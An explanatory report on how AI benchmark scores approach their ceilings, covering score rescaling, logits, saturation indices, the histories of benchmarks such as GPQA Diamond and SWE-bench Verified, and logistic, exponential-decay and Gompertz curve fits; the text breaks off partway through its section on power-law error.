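# S-curve and exponential-decay models of AI benchmark scores near their ceiling

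## What does it mean for a benchmark score to approach its ceiling?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. On most benchmarks, the score is the percentage of tasks a model got right. Forecasters plot the best scores against time and extend the trend to estimate when models will reach, say, 95 percent on a test of graduate-level science. No model can score above 100 percent, so a steady climb must slow before it reaches that ceiling, and forecasters need a curve that flattens. Many choose the logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. Others choose an exponential-decay curve, on which the gap to the ceiling shrinks by a constant proportion each year. Two such curves can fit the same past scores about equally well and still give different dates for a high score.

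### From tasks to a percentage

GPQA Diamond is a widely used benchmark of 198 graduate-level science questions, each with four options. According to *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from the model-testing company Vals AI, expert checkers answered these questions correctly, while at most one in three non-experts did. Each question is worth about half a percentage point, so a model with 189 right answers scores 95.45 percent. Other benchmarks ask for a number or working code instead of a letter, but the score is usually calculated the same way. The essay *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026) describes the typical benchmark as a grab-bag of tasks with a scoring rule such as "fraction completed".

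A benchmark score depends on more than the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and reports the average with a margin of error. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 55 percent, give or take 3, over Epoch AI's 16 runs, compared with a published claim of 65 percent. Epoch AI attributes such gaps to differences in settings, which developers often do not disclose. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They note that repeated runs with identical prompts can differ by 1 to 3 points, and that changing the testing software can move a score by more than 5. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) expresses a score as a function of the model, the benchmark and its version, the prompting method, the computing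 budget, the judge and the date, plus noise. A trend line through scores from many sources therefore mixes improvement in the models with changes in these other factors.

Forecasters mostly track the frontier score, the best score that any model has reached by a given date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) builds its default series by keeping only the models that scored strictly higher than every earlier release. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses nearly the same rule, placing a point on the frontier if no point to its left on the plot is higher. Over time, the frontier score can rise or stay level but never fall, so lucky runs can push it up without unlucky runs pulling it back down. This hardly matters while scores are rising by ten points a year, but near the ceiling, where several models score within a point or two of one another,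 luck may account for a fair part of the last few increases.

### Floor, ceiling and remaining error

The usable range of a benchmark is often narrower than 0 to 100. Its floor is the score expected from guessing, which is 25 percent on four-option questions and close to zero when the model must write out an answer. Models can score below this floor. In Epoch AI's evaluations on GPQA Diamond, Yi-34B-Chat scored 15 percent and open-mistral-7b scored 13 percent because answers in the wrong format received no points.

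The ceiling, at the other end, is the highest score a perfect solver could get. If the answer key is wrong on 5 questions in 100, a solver who answers everything correctly scores 95 percent. Auditors have found errors in the answer keys of several well-known benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) mention both limits in a footnote to their model of benchmark scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

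To compare scores across benchmarks with different limits, researchers rescale them:

rescaled score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose a model scores 85 percent on a four-option test whose ceiling is 95 percent. Random guessing would score about 25 percent, so the usable range is 70 points wide, from 25 to 95. The model has covered 60 of those points, so its rescaled score is 60/70, or about 0.857. The remaining error is the gap between the score and the ceiling, which is 10 points, not the 15 points between the score and 100 percent.

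*PoETa v2* (2025), a collection of Portuguese-language tests, shows why the floor matters for averages. A model that guesses at random gets 25 percent on a four-option task and about 0 on an open question, for a raw average of 12.5 percent. After rescaling, it gets 0 on both. Epoch AI applied the same formula to WeirdML V2, a benchmark of small machine-learning problems, and set any result below the floor to zero.

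Benchmarks vary more in how they define the top of the score range. *PoETa v2* uses the maximum possible score, while *Apodex Discovery* (2026), a set of research-like tasks, uses the best result known to be attainable, which may be just the best solution found so far. The second kind of ceiling is provisional, because someone may find a better solution.

The choice of ceiling has little effect in the middle of the range and a large one near the top. With a floor of 25, a score of 85 rescales to 0.857 under a ceiling of 95 and to 0.80 under a ceiling of 100. A score of 93 rescales to 0.971 and 0.907, which leaves 2.9 percent of the range still to be covered under the lower ceiling and 9.3 percent under the higher one. This remaining share is what a forecaster of high scores most needs to know, and it differs threefold between the two ceilings.

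### Why a straight line or an exponential fails

If the frontier score on a benchmark rises from 50 to 80 percent in a year, a straight line through those two points gains 30 points a year and passes 100 percent eight months later. An exponential, which multiplies the score by the same factor each year (here 1.6), passes it in under six months. Slower growth delays the crossing but doesn't prevent it, because any upward-sloping line or growing exponential eventually exceeds every fixed limit.

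In early 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, published charts with exponential curves fitted to scores on four benchmarks. One was GDPval, which compares a model's output on professional tasks with that of human experts. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a reply to Mollick, calculated that the GDPval curve, which doubled every 237 days and stood at 87 percent on March 5, would pass 100 percent around April 21. The curve for GPQA Diamond had already reached 100 percent at the end of 2025 and was drawn flat from there. It also ran above the scores of the eight most recent models.

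The GDPval curve fitted its data very closely, but so would many other rising curves, because there were only five data points. An exponential can fit a benchmark's early scores well, when they are low and far from the limit, but that fit is little evidence of how scores will behave near the limit. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of academic questions, no model on Mollick's chart had reached 40 percent, and the fitted curve would not reach 100 percent until early 2027, by the reply's estimate.

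A straight line introduces little error in a short forecast in the middle of the score range. Forecasting scores of 90 or 95 percent requires a curve with a built-in limit, because the trend bends in that range. The height at which the curve levels off, its asymptote, is only an estimate of the true ceiling.

### Equal steps in score are not equal in other terms

A model that goes from 50 to 55 percent has gained five points, and so has one that goes from 90 to 95. Counted in errors, the two gains are very different. The first model used to fail 50 tasks in 100 and now fails 45, so it has removed a tenth of its errors. The second has gone from 10 failures to 5 and removed half. (This takes the ceiling as 100 percent. If the ceiling is 95, the second model has removed all the error there was to remove.)

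Odds give a consistent way to measure how close a score is to its ceiling. For a score p, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the odds are p/(1 − p), the number of successes for each failure. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Score (percent) | Failures per 100 tasks | Odds | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| 55 | 45 | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| 90 | 10 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 95 | 5 | 19 | 2.94 |
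| 99 | 1 | 99 | 4.60 |

On the logit scale, the step from 90 to 95 percent is almost four times as long as the step from 50 to 55, and the four-point step from 95 to 99 is longer still. The logit grows without limit as the score nears 100 percent, and a score of exactly 100 has no finite logit. A forecaster can therefore draw a straight line through logits, extend it as far as they like, and convert it back to percentages without exceeding 100 percent.

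When the floor is above zero or the ceiling is below 100 percent, the rescaled score replaces p, and the odds become (score − floor)/(ceiling − score). The model that scored 85 percent in the earlier example has odds of 60 to 10, or 6.

Researchers use logits for practical reasons. Zeng and Papailiopoulos wanted to predict unpublished scores from published ones. They tried seven transformations of the scores and twelve prediction methods. Among the methods that could predict every missing score, the best used logits and had a median error of 4.6 points. Ho and colleagues compared the logit of models' GPQA Diamond scores with the logarithm of their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A linear relation between the two accounted for about 75 percent of the variation. These results make the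 logit a convenient scale, but they do not establish that one unit of logit always represents the same amount of ability.

Equal steps in score may also represent unequal gains in ability, for a reason that no formula can correct. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* points out that a benchmark's makers may have chosen many tasks of similar difficulty, so that a small improvement in models produces a large jump in score. The version of FrontierMath that the essay discusses had 300 hard mathematics problems, so a jump of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved. Those 60 could reflect a broad gain in mathematical skill or a single technique that solved 60 similar problems, and the percentage and its logit would be the same in both cases. The essay concludes that such scores can rank models loosely and mark milestones, but that people should not extend trend lines through them at all. That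 seems too strict for predicting when a score will reach a given level, since this prediction is only about the benchmark itself, but it is a fair warning against reading the slope as the speed of AI progress.

### Saturation and stagnation

People who work with benchmarks call one "saturated" when it has stopped being useful, but they use the word in at least three senses. Some mean that scores are close to the maximum, others that models have reached human level, and others that the benchmark can no longer rank the best models. The Humanity's Last Exam paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, makes the first kind of complaint about MMLU, an older multi-subject exam on which models score above 90 percent.

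Human level may be well below a benchmark's ceiling, in which case models can pass it and still differ measurably from one another. This is one reason *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, rejects human performance as the test for saturation. The other is that human baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured. The paper instead defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and approaching the benchmark's ceiling. This report uses "saturation" in that sense from here on.

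Vals AI has stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models, giving saturation as the reason. On September 1, 2026, the leader on its list had 95.45 percent and the tenth model 93.18, a difference of four or five questions out of 198. With so few questions, chance alone produces gaps of that size. Akhtar and colleagues treat two scores as alike when they differ by less than about two standard errors (the standard error is the usual measure of how far chance moves a result). With all 198 questions counted, that margin is between 4 and 5 points for scores in the 90s, and the first 24 models on the list fall within it. This comparison is rough because all the models answered the same questions, and a question-by-question comparison could separate some of them. The study's default margin is wider because it replaces the number of questions with its square root to keep very large test sets from dominating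 the results. On GPQA Diamond, that would count a 16-point gap as a tie, which is too generous for judging a single benchmark.

Akhtar and colleagues use the term "stagnation" when the top models score alike but well below the ceiling. If five models tie at 40 percent, the test may be too noisy to separate them, or they may share a weakness that a new training method will remove. In the second case, scores can start climbing again, so a curve fitted during stagnation may level off at 40 percent and miss the later gains.

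Telling saturation from stagnation requires an estimate of the ceiling, and a good one is usually unavailable. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score observed so far, which by construction puts the leading model at the ceiling. They acknowledge that their index can therefore be high even when models cluster at a low score. The earlier *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation*, a Stanford HAI interview about the university's annual AI Index, called benchmarks saturated when their yearly gains had nearly stopped. Its example was ImageNet, an image classification test on which the best system scored 91 percent in 2021 and the record rose by only 0.1 point in 2022. ImageNet was saturated if about 9 percent of its labels were wrong or undecidable, but it had only stagnated if nearly all of them were right, because the best systems were then still misclassifying almost one image in eleven.

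## How quickly have benchmarks reached their ceilings?

The highest score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 6.9 percent to more than 98 percent in under four years. On GPQA Diamond, it rose from 38.8 percent to more than 90 percent in two years. Progress was slower on one test of tax questions, where the leading model in early 2026 scored less than three points higher than a model from November 2024. Most published benchmarks have too few recorded scores to fit a useful curve.

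### Dates and scores for well-known benchmarks

Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, gives frontier scores from early 2026. For MATH and GPQA Diamond, Akhtar and colleagues recorded the best score in the paper that introduced each benchmark, along with the top five scores of 2025. The date of the first GPQA Diamond score above 90 percent comes from Vals AI's list. The latest score, 96.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, comes from the *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* results page of Artificial Analysis, another model-testing company.

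SWE-bench Verified gives a model a codebase and a description of a real software problem, and the model has to write a patch that fixes it. ARC-AGI-2 consists of grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case.

| Benchmark | Released | Earlier score (percent) | First score above 90 percent | Later score (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | March 2021 | 6.9 (GPT-2) | January 2025 or before | 99.2 (o3, 2025) |
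| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 38.8 (GPT-4) | November 2025 | 96.3 (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2024 | 63.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025) | None by February 2026 | 76.8 (Claude Opus 4.5, February 2026) |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | 2024 (Tier 4 is a later expansion) | Near 0 | None by the end of 2025 | 31.3 (GPT-5.2 Pro, end of 2025) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2025 | Under 10 (models of 2024) | None by the end of 2025 | 38.3 (end of 2025) |
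| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | 45.1 (Gemini 3 Deep Think, preview) | None by February 2026 | 84.6 (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |

The fourth column gives the models' release dates, which are close enough for intervals measured in years. The last four rows only cover results up to late 2025 or early 2026. Models have improved a good deal since then, so "none" means none as of then.

Scores within a row are not always strictly comparable. The 2021 MATH score is for the full test, while the 2025 score is for a 500-problem subset. The FrontierMath scores predate a June 2026 version that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.2 scored 43.3 percent at one reasoning setting, 52.9 percent at a higher one and 72.9 percent with an added refinement step. That spread of almost 30 points is about as large as the one-year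 gain on Humanity's Last Exam.

Several older benchmarks were already nearly saturated before most of these existed. MMLU dates from 2020, and the best models score above 90 percent on it. Akhtar and colleagues give HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks from 2021, as their example of a test that saturated rapidly, with top systems at nearly identical scores. GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, also dates from 2021, though strong models still miss an occasional question. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) includes one that GPT-5.5 Pro regularly gets wrong. It is apparently an accidental trick question, and people get it wrong too.

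Stanford HAI reports that 42 percent of GSM8K questions are invalid, but that figure may not apply to the whole test. Its chart labels the figure "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. That would be 21 questions, not 42 percent of the test.

The original ARC-AGI puzzles, from 2019, lasted much longer than any of these. Akhtar and colleagues still rated ARC-AGI as unsaturated about six years after its release.

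### Have the intervals become shorter?

Stanford HAI writes that evaluations meant to challenge models for years now saturate in months, but elsewhere in the same chapter it writes that harder tests often remain useful for "only a few years". Its main example of saturation within months is Humanity's Last Exam, where the top score rose about 30 points in a year but reached only 38.3 percent, so the benchmark has not saturated.

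The intervals with known dates get shorter. Models passed 90 percent on MATH within 46 months of its release, and on GPQA Diamond after 24. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, came out in 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro passed 90 percent on it in November 2025, less than two years later.

There are good reasons to doubt that these three falling numbers show a trend. The MATH figure is an upper limit, because an earlier model may have passed 90 percent. The starting scores also differ. GPT-2 got almost nothing right on MATH, while GPT-4 already scored well above chance on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark appeared.

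The more serious problem is that recent benchmarks can only be counted if they reached 90 percent quickly. A benchmark from 2024 that had passed 90 percent by the end of 2025 must have done so in under two years. Slower benchmarks from 2024 are left out because they haven't reached 90 percent yet, while equally slow ones from 2020 have had time to reach it and are included. A fair test would follow every benchmark released in a given year, including those still below 90 percent, and measure what share had passed that score after 12, 24 and 36 months. The evidence here makes it plausible that the intervals are getting shorter, but doesn't prove it.

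There is better evidence that scores can now climb very fast through the middle of the range. In Stanford HAI's figures, the frontier score on GAIA, a test of multi-step questions that often require web browsing, rose from about 20 percent in January 2025 to 74.5 percent in September. OSWorld, which tests whether AI agents can operate a computer, rose from roughly 12 to 66.3 percent. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 20 to 77.3 percent in about a year.

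None of these climbs reached the last 20 points, which can take much longer. On GPQA Diamond, the frontier score rose 49 points in about thirteen months after release, reaching 87.7 percent with OpenAI's o3 in late 2024. It has gained fewer than nine points since. On Vals AI's list, a preview model from February 2026 still ranked first in September, ahead of newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1.

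Scores on a few benchmarks have barely changed. TaxEval has more than 1,500 tax questions with expert-checked answers. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 74.5 percent on it, and the leading model in early 2026 scored 77.1. On GPQA Diamond, by contrast, the same version of GPT-4o is more than 41 points behind the leader. The scores alone don't show whether TaxEval is saturated, with a ceiling in the high 70s, or has stagnated. In either case, a curve with its asymptote at 100 percent would predict its scores poorly.

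### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified fell out of favour before its leaderboard showed a score near 100 percent. In February 2026, the top ten scores on the leaderboard Stanford HAI used, which runs every model with the same agent software, were between 70.8 and 76.8 percent. Stanford HAI also reports that performance rose from about 60 percent of a human baseline in 2024 to "close to 100%" of it in 2025, but these figures are not percentages of tasks solved.

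Scaling scores to human performance can also make a model's lead over humans look larger or smaller than it is, because the human baselines vary. For GPQA Diamond, Stanford HAI uses an expert score of 81.2 percent, while Artificial Analysis quotes 65 percent for experts with PhDs. A model that scores 93 percent is at 115 percent of the first baseline and 143 percent of the second.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. According to Akhtar and colleagues, OpenAI said that many of the tasks models often failed had flawed tests, which rejected working patches. It also said that scores increasingly depended on whether a model had seen the relevant code repositories in training, and less on general coding ability.

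Tests that reject working patches lower scores and put the ceiling somewhere below 100 percent, while exposure in training raises scores without any matching gain in skill. Together, these faults make a cluster of models scoring in the 70s very hard to interpret. The cluster could be close to the true ceiling or well below it, and a model that scores higher may have learned to satisfy the faulty tests. Anyone who fitted a curve to these scores to forecast when models would reach 95 percent would have been forecasting a score that had largely stopped measuring coding ability.

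### The older record in vision and language

It is easy to pick individual cases like these to suit an argument. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) contains the largest systematic collection of score histories, covering 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. The scores come from Papers With Code, a public repository of AI results, and run from 2008 to mid-2021, before the current generation of language models.

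Only 1,935 of those benchmarks, or 51 percent, had results from three or more dates. To study the shape of progress, the researchers kept only histories with at least five entries spread over at least a year. That left 1,079 histories from 654 benchmarks, about one-sixth of the full set. (A benchmark with several scoring measures can supply several histories.)

They then sorted the histories with a self-organising map, a type of neural network that places curves of similar shape close together. It produced three clusters:

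| Shape of the history | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly steady growth | 460 | 43 percent |
| Early rise, then little further gain | 378 | 35 percent |
| Little gain, then a sudden jump | 241 | 22 percent |

The 35 percent of benchmarks in the middle row were not necessarily saturated. Ott and colleagues note that scores can flatten because the benchmark has reached its ceiling, the technology has stopped improving, or researchers have lost interest. They had no reliable ceilings for most benchmarks, so they judged each benchmark's history against its own best result. A benchmark that stopped at 60 percent because researchers lost interest can therefore have the same shape as one that stopped at 98 percent because there was nothing left to gain.

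The shape also depends on when the data end. The researchers used ImageNet to illustrate steady growth, but about a year later it was an example of saturation in the Stanford interview on the AI Index. The last row of the table shows that the reverse can happen too. The second and third clusters both contain long flat stretches, and in 241 of these 619 histories the flat stretch came before a sharp rise. A levelling curve fitted during that stretch would have put the asymptote far too low.

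Ott and colleagues checked a sample of papers and estimated that Papers With Code held only about a third of the record-setting results. Gaps that large could make a steady climb look like a plateau followed by a jump, so the exact split between the clusters is unreliable. It is safer to conclude that all three shapes were common.

### Sixty language benchmarks and a saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues examined a smaller and much more recent set of 60 benchmarks. They started with 190 benchmarks from 61 reports that AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, kept only those that appeared in at least five reports, and added others to fill gaps, such as multilingual tests. Every benchmark in the final set had to be text-only and have a clear scoring procedure and a reasonably current leaderboard.

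For each benchmark they computed an index of how tightly the top five models cluster. Let s₁ be the best score and s₅ the fifth best, both as fractions, and let n be the number of questions. Then

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores, except that it uses the square root of n where the usual formula uses n. R is the score gap between the first and fifth models divided by SE. If the two models tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. The index falls to 0.37 when R is 1 and to 0.02 when R is 2.

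The researchers call saturation "high" at 0.7 or above, where the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors, and "very high" at 0.9 or above, where the gap is less than a third of a standard error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

The 29 benchmarks include an unknown number on which models may still have a long way to go, because a high index can also mean stagnation. LiveBench, whose makers refresh its questions regularly, has an index of 0.99, close to the maximum, although the best models score only about 79 percent on it. Akhtar and colleagues say this suggests stagnation. The formula also gives a higher index when scores are in the middle of the range than when the same gap occurs near the top, because chance variation is largest around 50 percent. On a 500-question test, a one-point gap between 50 and 49 percent gives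 an index of 0.996, while a one-point gap between 99.2 and 98.2 percent gives 0.92.

The square root of n matters even more. The next table shows the results of repeating the calculation with every question counted, for the five benchmarks for which the paper gives full workings.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Published index | Index with every question counted |
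|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH (500-problem subset) | 500 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.90 | 0.77 | Below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.70 | 0.55 | Below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.40 | 0.22 | Below 0.01 |

Three of the five benchmarks count as highly saturated in the published version. When every question counts, only LiveBench, the one that looks stagnant, still does, although the order of the five stays the same. Akhtar and colleagues found that the two versions also rank all 60 benchmarks very similarly (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3 percent keep the same label. The ranking is therefore fairly reliable, but the finding that "nearly half are saturated" depends largely on the chosen formula.

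Counting every question does not fix the index either. The MATH subset then gets a "low" value of 0.14, even though the top five models all score between 98.2 and 99.2 percent. The gap between first and fifth is five problems, or 1.4 standard errors, which is not statistically significant by the usual test. A measure that also included the distance to an estimated ceiling would rate the MATH subset as saturated and LiveBench as stagnant, which seems right for both.

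### Age, secrecy and size

Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to have a high index. Of those more than 60 months old, 54.5 percent had one, compared with 42.9 percent of those released within the past 24 months. The difference was not statistically significant, and the average index rose only from 0.51 in the youngest group to 0.60 in the oldest. In a regression that included many properties, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects.

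Akhtar and colleagues conclude that benchmarks saturate through repeated exposure. The small gap between the age groups could also mean that newer benchmarks saturate so quickly that they have almost caught up with older ones. The study covers 60 benchmarks at a single point in time, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. Doing so would require scores for the same benchmarks at several dates, which the researchers recommend collecting.

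The study found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, although hiding the questions should in theory help, since models cannot memorise answers that never reach their training data. Its authors advise against relying on private test sets alone. The advice is sensible, but the evidence is thin. Of the benchmarks, 56 were public and only 4 were private, so the study could easily have missed even a fairly large protective effect.

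The comparison between 28 multiple-choice and 31 open-ended benchmarks of similar age is more reliable, and it also found no meaningful difference. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, but the study describes this result as suggestive because the benchmark types also differed in age overall.

Larger benchmarks had lower saturation partly because the formula for the index includes n, the number of questions. Two benchmarks with identical scores but different numbers of questions will always get different values. The researchers recommend larger benchmarks for their lower saturation, and the recommendation still holds on ordinary statistical grounds, because more questions allow evaluators to detect smaller differences between models. But the lower saturation does not show that scores on a large benchmark take longer to reach the ceiling.

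### Which benchmarks leave a curve

All these records share a bias from how benchmarks are created. People mostly write new benchmarks because models have mastered the old ones, and they choose tasks that current models fail. Epoch AI says new benchmarks have to find the places "where models still struggle". The first score from a frontier model is therefore low by design, however capable models are in general at the time.

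The same choice may cause some of the early rise. Suppose designers test a thousand questions on today's best models and keep the ones the models get wrong. Some of those questions are too hard for the models, but the models missed others because of bad luck or a quirk of wording. Next year's models will get many of these others right even if they are hardly better overall. The score then jumps soon after release, and a forecaster who extends that first slope will overestimate later scores.

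Epoch AI describes the familiar recipe for a reasoning benchmark as text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do in several hours, and considers it obsolete. These tasks cover a fairly narrow range of difficulty, too hard for the models of the day but within reach of a good specialist, and models have moved through that range quickly. Other tasks can be hard for reasons that have little to do with expertise. When Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models at which step of the manual each part first appears, the top models scored around 40 percent. The speed at which models have reached the ceilings of classic benchmarks is weak evidence about how fast they will improve on tasks like that one.

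A second bias is that benchmarks nobody runs have no curve to study, and such neglect is common. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, Ott and colleagues found that the most popular 22 percent attracted as many papers as all the rest. The 2026 study also excludes unpopular benchmarks, because it requires five appearances in developers' reports. The direction of this bias is hard to determine, because researchers may ignore a benchmark that is too easy, one so hard that every model scores near zero, or one that covers the same ground as a better-known benchmark. If the very hard ones are missing most often, the remaining records make saturation look faster and more certain than it is.

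Evaluators can also stop running a benchmark once models score well on it. Vals AI, for example, has retired GPQA Diamond and will add no more scores to its record for that benchmark. Scores therefore become scarce as the frontier nears the ceiling, when forecasters most need them to tell one flattening curve from another.

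## Which curves are used, and what does each assume?

The logistic curve in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* has only two parameters, a slope and a position, so its floor is fixed at 0 and its ceiling at 100 percent. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, let the asymptote vary and fitted a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve and a straight line to the frontier scores of five benchmarks. On a standard measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, the logistic did best on MMLU and GPQA Diamond, the Gompertz on HumanEval, and the straight line on GSM8K and MATH.

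These wins are weak evidence, because each benchmark had only 7 to 10 data points and the logistic and Gompertz fits were nearly tied on all five. The estimated asymptotes were also unreliable. The HumanEval curve levelled off at 104 percent, which is impossible, and the GPQA Diamond curve at 92 percent, which models have since passed. When two curves fit about equally well, a forecast of the last few percentage points depends on what the chosen curve assumes.

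In the formulas below, p is the score, c is the ceiling (the asymptote, in a fitted curve) and t is the time in years. Any floor has already been subtracted from both p and c.

The curves are easiest to compare by how fast the remaining error, c − p, shrinks as a proportion of itself:

closing rate = (dp/dt) / (c − p)

Here dp/dt is how fast the score rises. A constant closing rate of 0.7 per year halves the remaining error in about a year.

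### The logistic curve

p = c / (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀)))

dp/dt = r p (1 − p/c)

The score's growth rate is r times the current score times the fraction of the ceiling c still to be covered. Growth is therefore slow when the score is near zero or near the ceiling. It is fastest at the inflection point, c/2, which the score reaches at date t₀ while gaining rc/4 per year.

For a logistic curve with score p and ceiling c, the odds p/(c − p) equal exp(r(t − t₀)), so they grow by the same factor every year. If r is 1.1, they about triple each year, and with a ceiling of 100 percent, a score of 50 percent rises to 75, 90 and 96.4 percent in successive years. The curve is symmetric, so the climb from 10 to 50 percent of the ceiling takes as long as the climb from 50 to 90. The full climb from 10 to 90 percent takes ln(81)/r years, or about four years when r is 1.1. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel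 chip density* uses this span to describe successive waves of chip technology.

Far below the ceiling, 1 − p/c is close to 1, so the logistic is almost the same as exponential growth. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the model evaluator METR, makes this point about time horizons, arguing that until the data show levelling off, nobody can tell from them whether or when a plateau will come.

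Researchers have long used the logistic to model how new technologies spread. *Resource competition and technological diversity* (Mustafin and Kantarbayeva, 2021) describes it as a model of word of mouth: people adopt a technology after meeting others who already use it, so the number of new users depends on how many users and non-users there are. On a benchmark, unsolved tasks take the place of non-users. The closing rate is r p/c, so an unsolved task becomes more likely to be solved in the coming month as models solve more of the others.

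### The exponential-decay curve

p = c − (c − p₀) exp(−kt)

dp/dt = k(c − p)

Here p₀ is the starting score and k is the constant closing rate. The remaining error halves every ln(2)/k years. With a half-life of one year and a ceiling of 100 percent, a score of 50 percent rises to 75 percent after one year, 87.5 percent after two and 93.75 percent after three.

Mustafin and Kantarbayeva trace this equation to a model in which people learn of a product only from advertising. Every non-user has the same chance of adopting it in the coming month, however many others already have. For a benchmark, this means the chance of solving an unsolved task does not depend on how many tasks models have already solved.

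The curve, which foresters call the Mitscherlich equation, is steepest at the start and has no inflection point. *Relationship between Modelling Accuracy and Inflection Point Attributes of Several Equations* lists it as the only one of seven growth curves without one. It therefore cannot describe a slow start, and a forecaster can only use it from a date when scores are already climbing. In the example above, the score would have been zero a year before it reached 50 percent, and negative before that.

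The Bass model, also from research on technology adoption, combines the two mechanisms. Its closing rate is k + r p/c. Setting r to zero gives exponential decay, and setting k to zero gives the logistic.

### Where the two curves part

The logistic rate equation can also be written as

dp/dt = r (p/c) (c − p)

Near the ceiling, p/c is almost 1, so the logistic equation reduces to dp/dt ≈ r(c − p), which is the equation for exponential decay with k = r. The two curves have nearly the same shape there, so a forecaster whose data all come from that range can use either with little difference in the result.

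The choice of curve matters when the data come from the middle of the range. Suppose a logistic curve and an exponential-decay curve both pass through half the ceiling with the same slope. Both have a closing rate of r/2 at that point, but the logistic's rate rises toward r as the score nears the ceiling, while the exponential-decay curve's rate stays at r/2. The last errors therefore disappear almost twice as fast under the logistic.

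The logistic and exponential-decay curves differ less as the data get closer to the ceiling. If the curves match at 80 percent of the ceiling, the rate at which the logistic closes the remaining gap can rise by only another quarter. If they match at 95 percent, it can rise by only about a twentieth. A later section shows how this affects forecast dates.

### The Gompertz curve

p = c exp(−b exp(−at))

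dp/dt = a p ln(c/p)

The constant a sets how fast the curve rises, and b shifts it along the time axis. The inflection point is at t = ln(b)/a, where the curve has reached c/e, or about 37 percent of the ceiling. Growth slows over the remaining 63 percent of the range.

*Understanding patient-derived tumor organoid growth through an integrated imaging and mathematical modeling*, a study of lab-grown tumours, explains how the Gompertz curve differs from the logistic. Both start with growth proportional to current size, but the proportional growth rate falls linearly with size on the logistic and decays exponentially with time on the Gompertz. Mustafin and Kantarbayeva describe Gompertz growth physically as depending on a catalyst that the growing mass does not use up but that breaks down on its own. A Gompertz curve for benchmark scores would fit a source of progress that fades on a fixed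 schedule, whatever the score.

The Gompertz curve approaches its ceiling exponentially, although many descriptions stress its long, slow tail. The tail is long compared with the curve's steep start. Near the ceiling, ln(c/p) is approximately (c − p)/c, so the rate equation becomes dp/dt ≈ a(c − p). The closing rate, which is the fraction of the remaining gap closed per unit of time, is 0.69a at half the ceiling and approaches a near the ceiling, an increase by a factor of 1.44. Over the same range, the closing rate stays constant for exponential decay and doubles for the logistic, so the Gompertz curve falls between them.

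### Faster and slower tails

A Gaussian cumulative curve is also S-shaped:

p = c Φ((t − m)/s)

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve's area that lies below z, m is the date of the midpoint, and s sets how stretched the curve is. The yearly gain in score follows the bell curve, so the inflection point is at half the ceiling. This S-curve would arise if task difficulties formed a bell curve and the level of difficulty that models could handle rose at a steady rate.

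The cumulative Gaussian curve is very hard to tell from a logistic around the midpoint. When the two have the same slope there, the Gaussian has 15.9 percent of the ceiling left to cover one standard deviation (s) after the midpoint, and the logistic has 16.9 percent. After three standard deviations, the Gaussian has 0.13 percent left and the logistic has 0.83 percent, about six times as much. The Gaussian's closing rate, the proportion of the remaining error it removes per unit of time, keeps rising roughly in line with the time since the midpoint.

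Power-law error is at the other extreme:

c − p = D / t^m

dp/dt = m(c − p)/t

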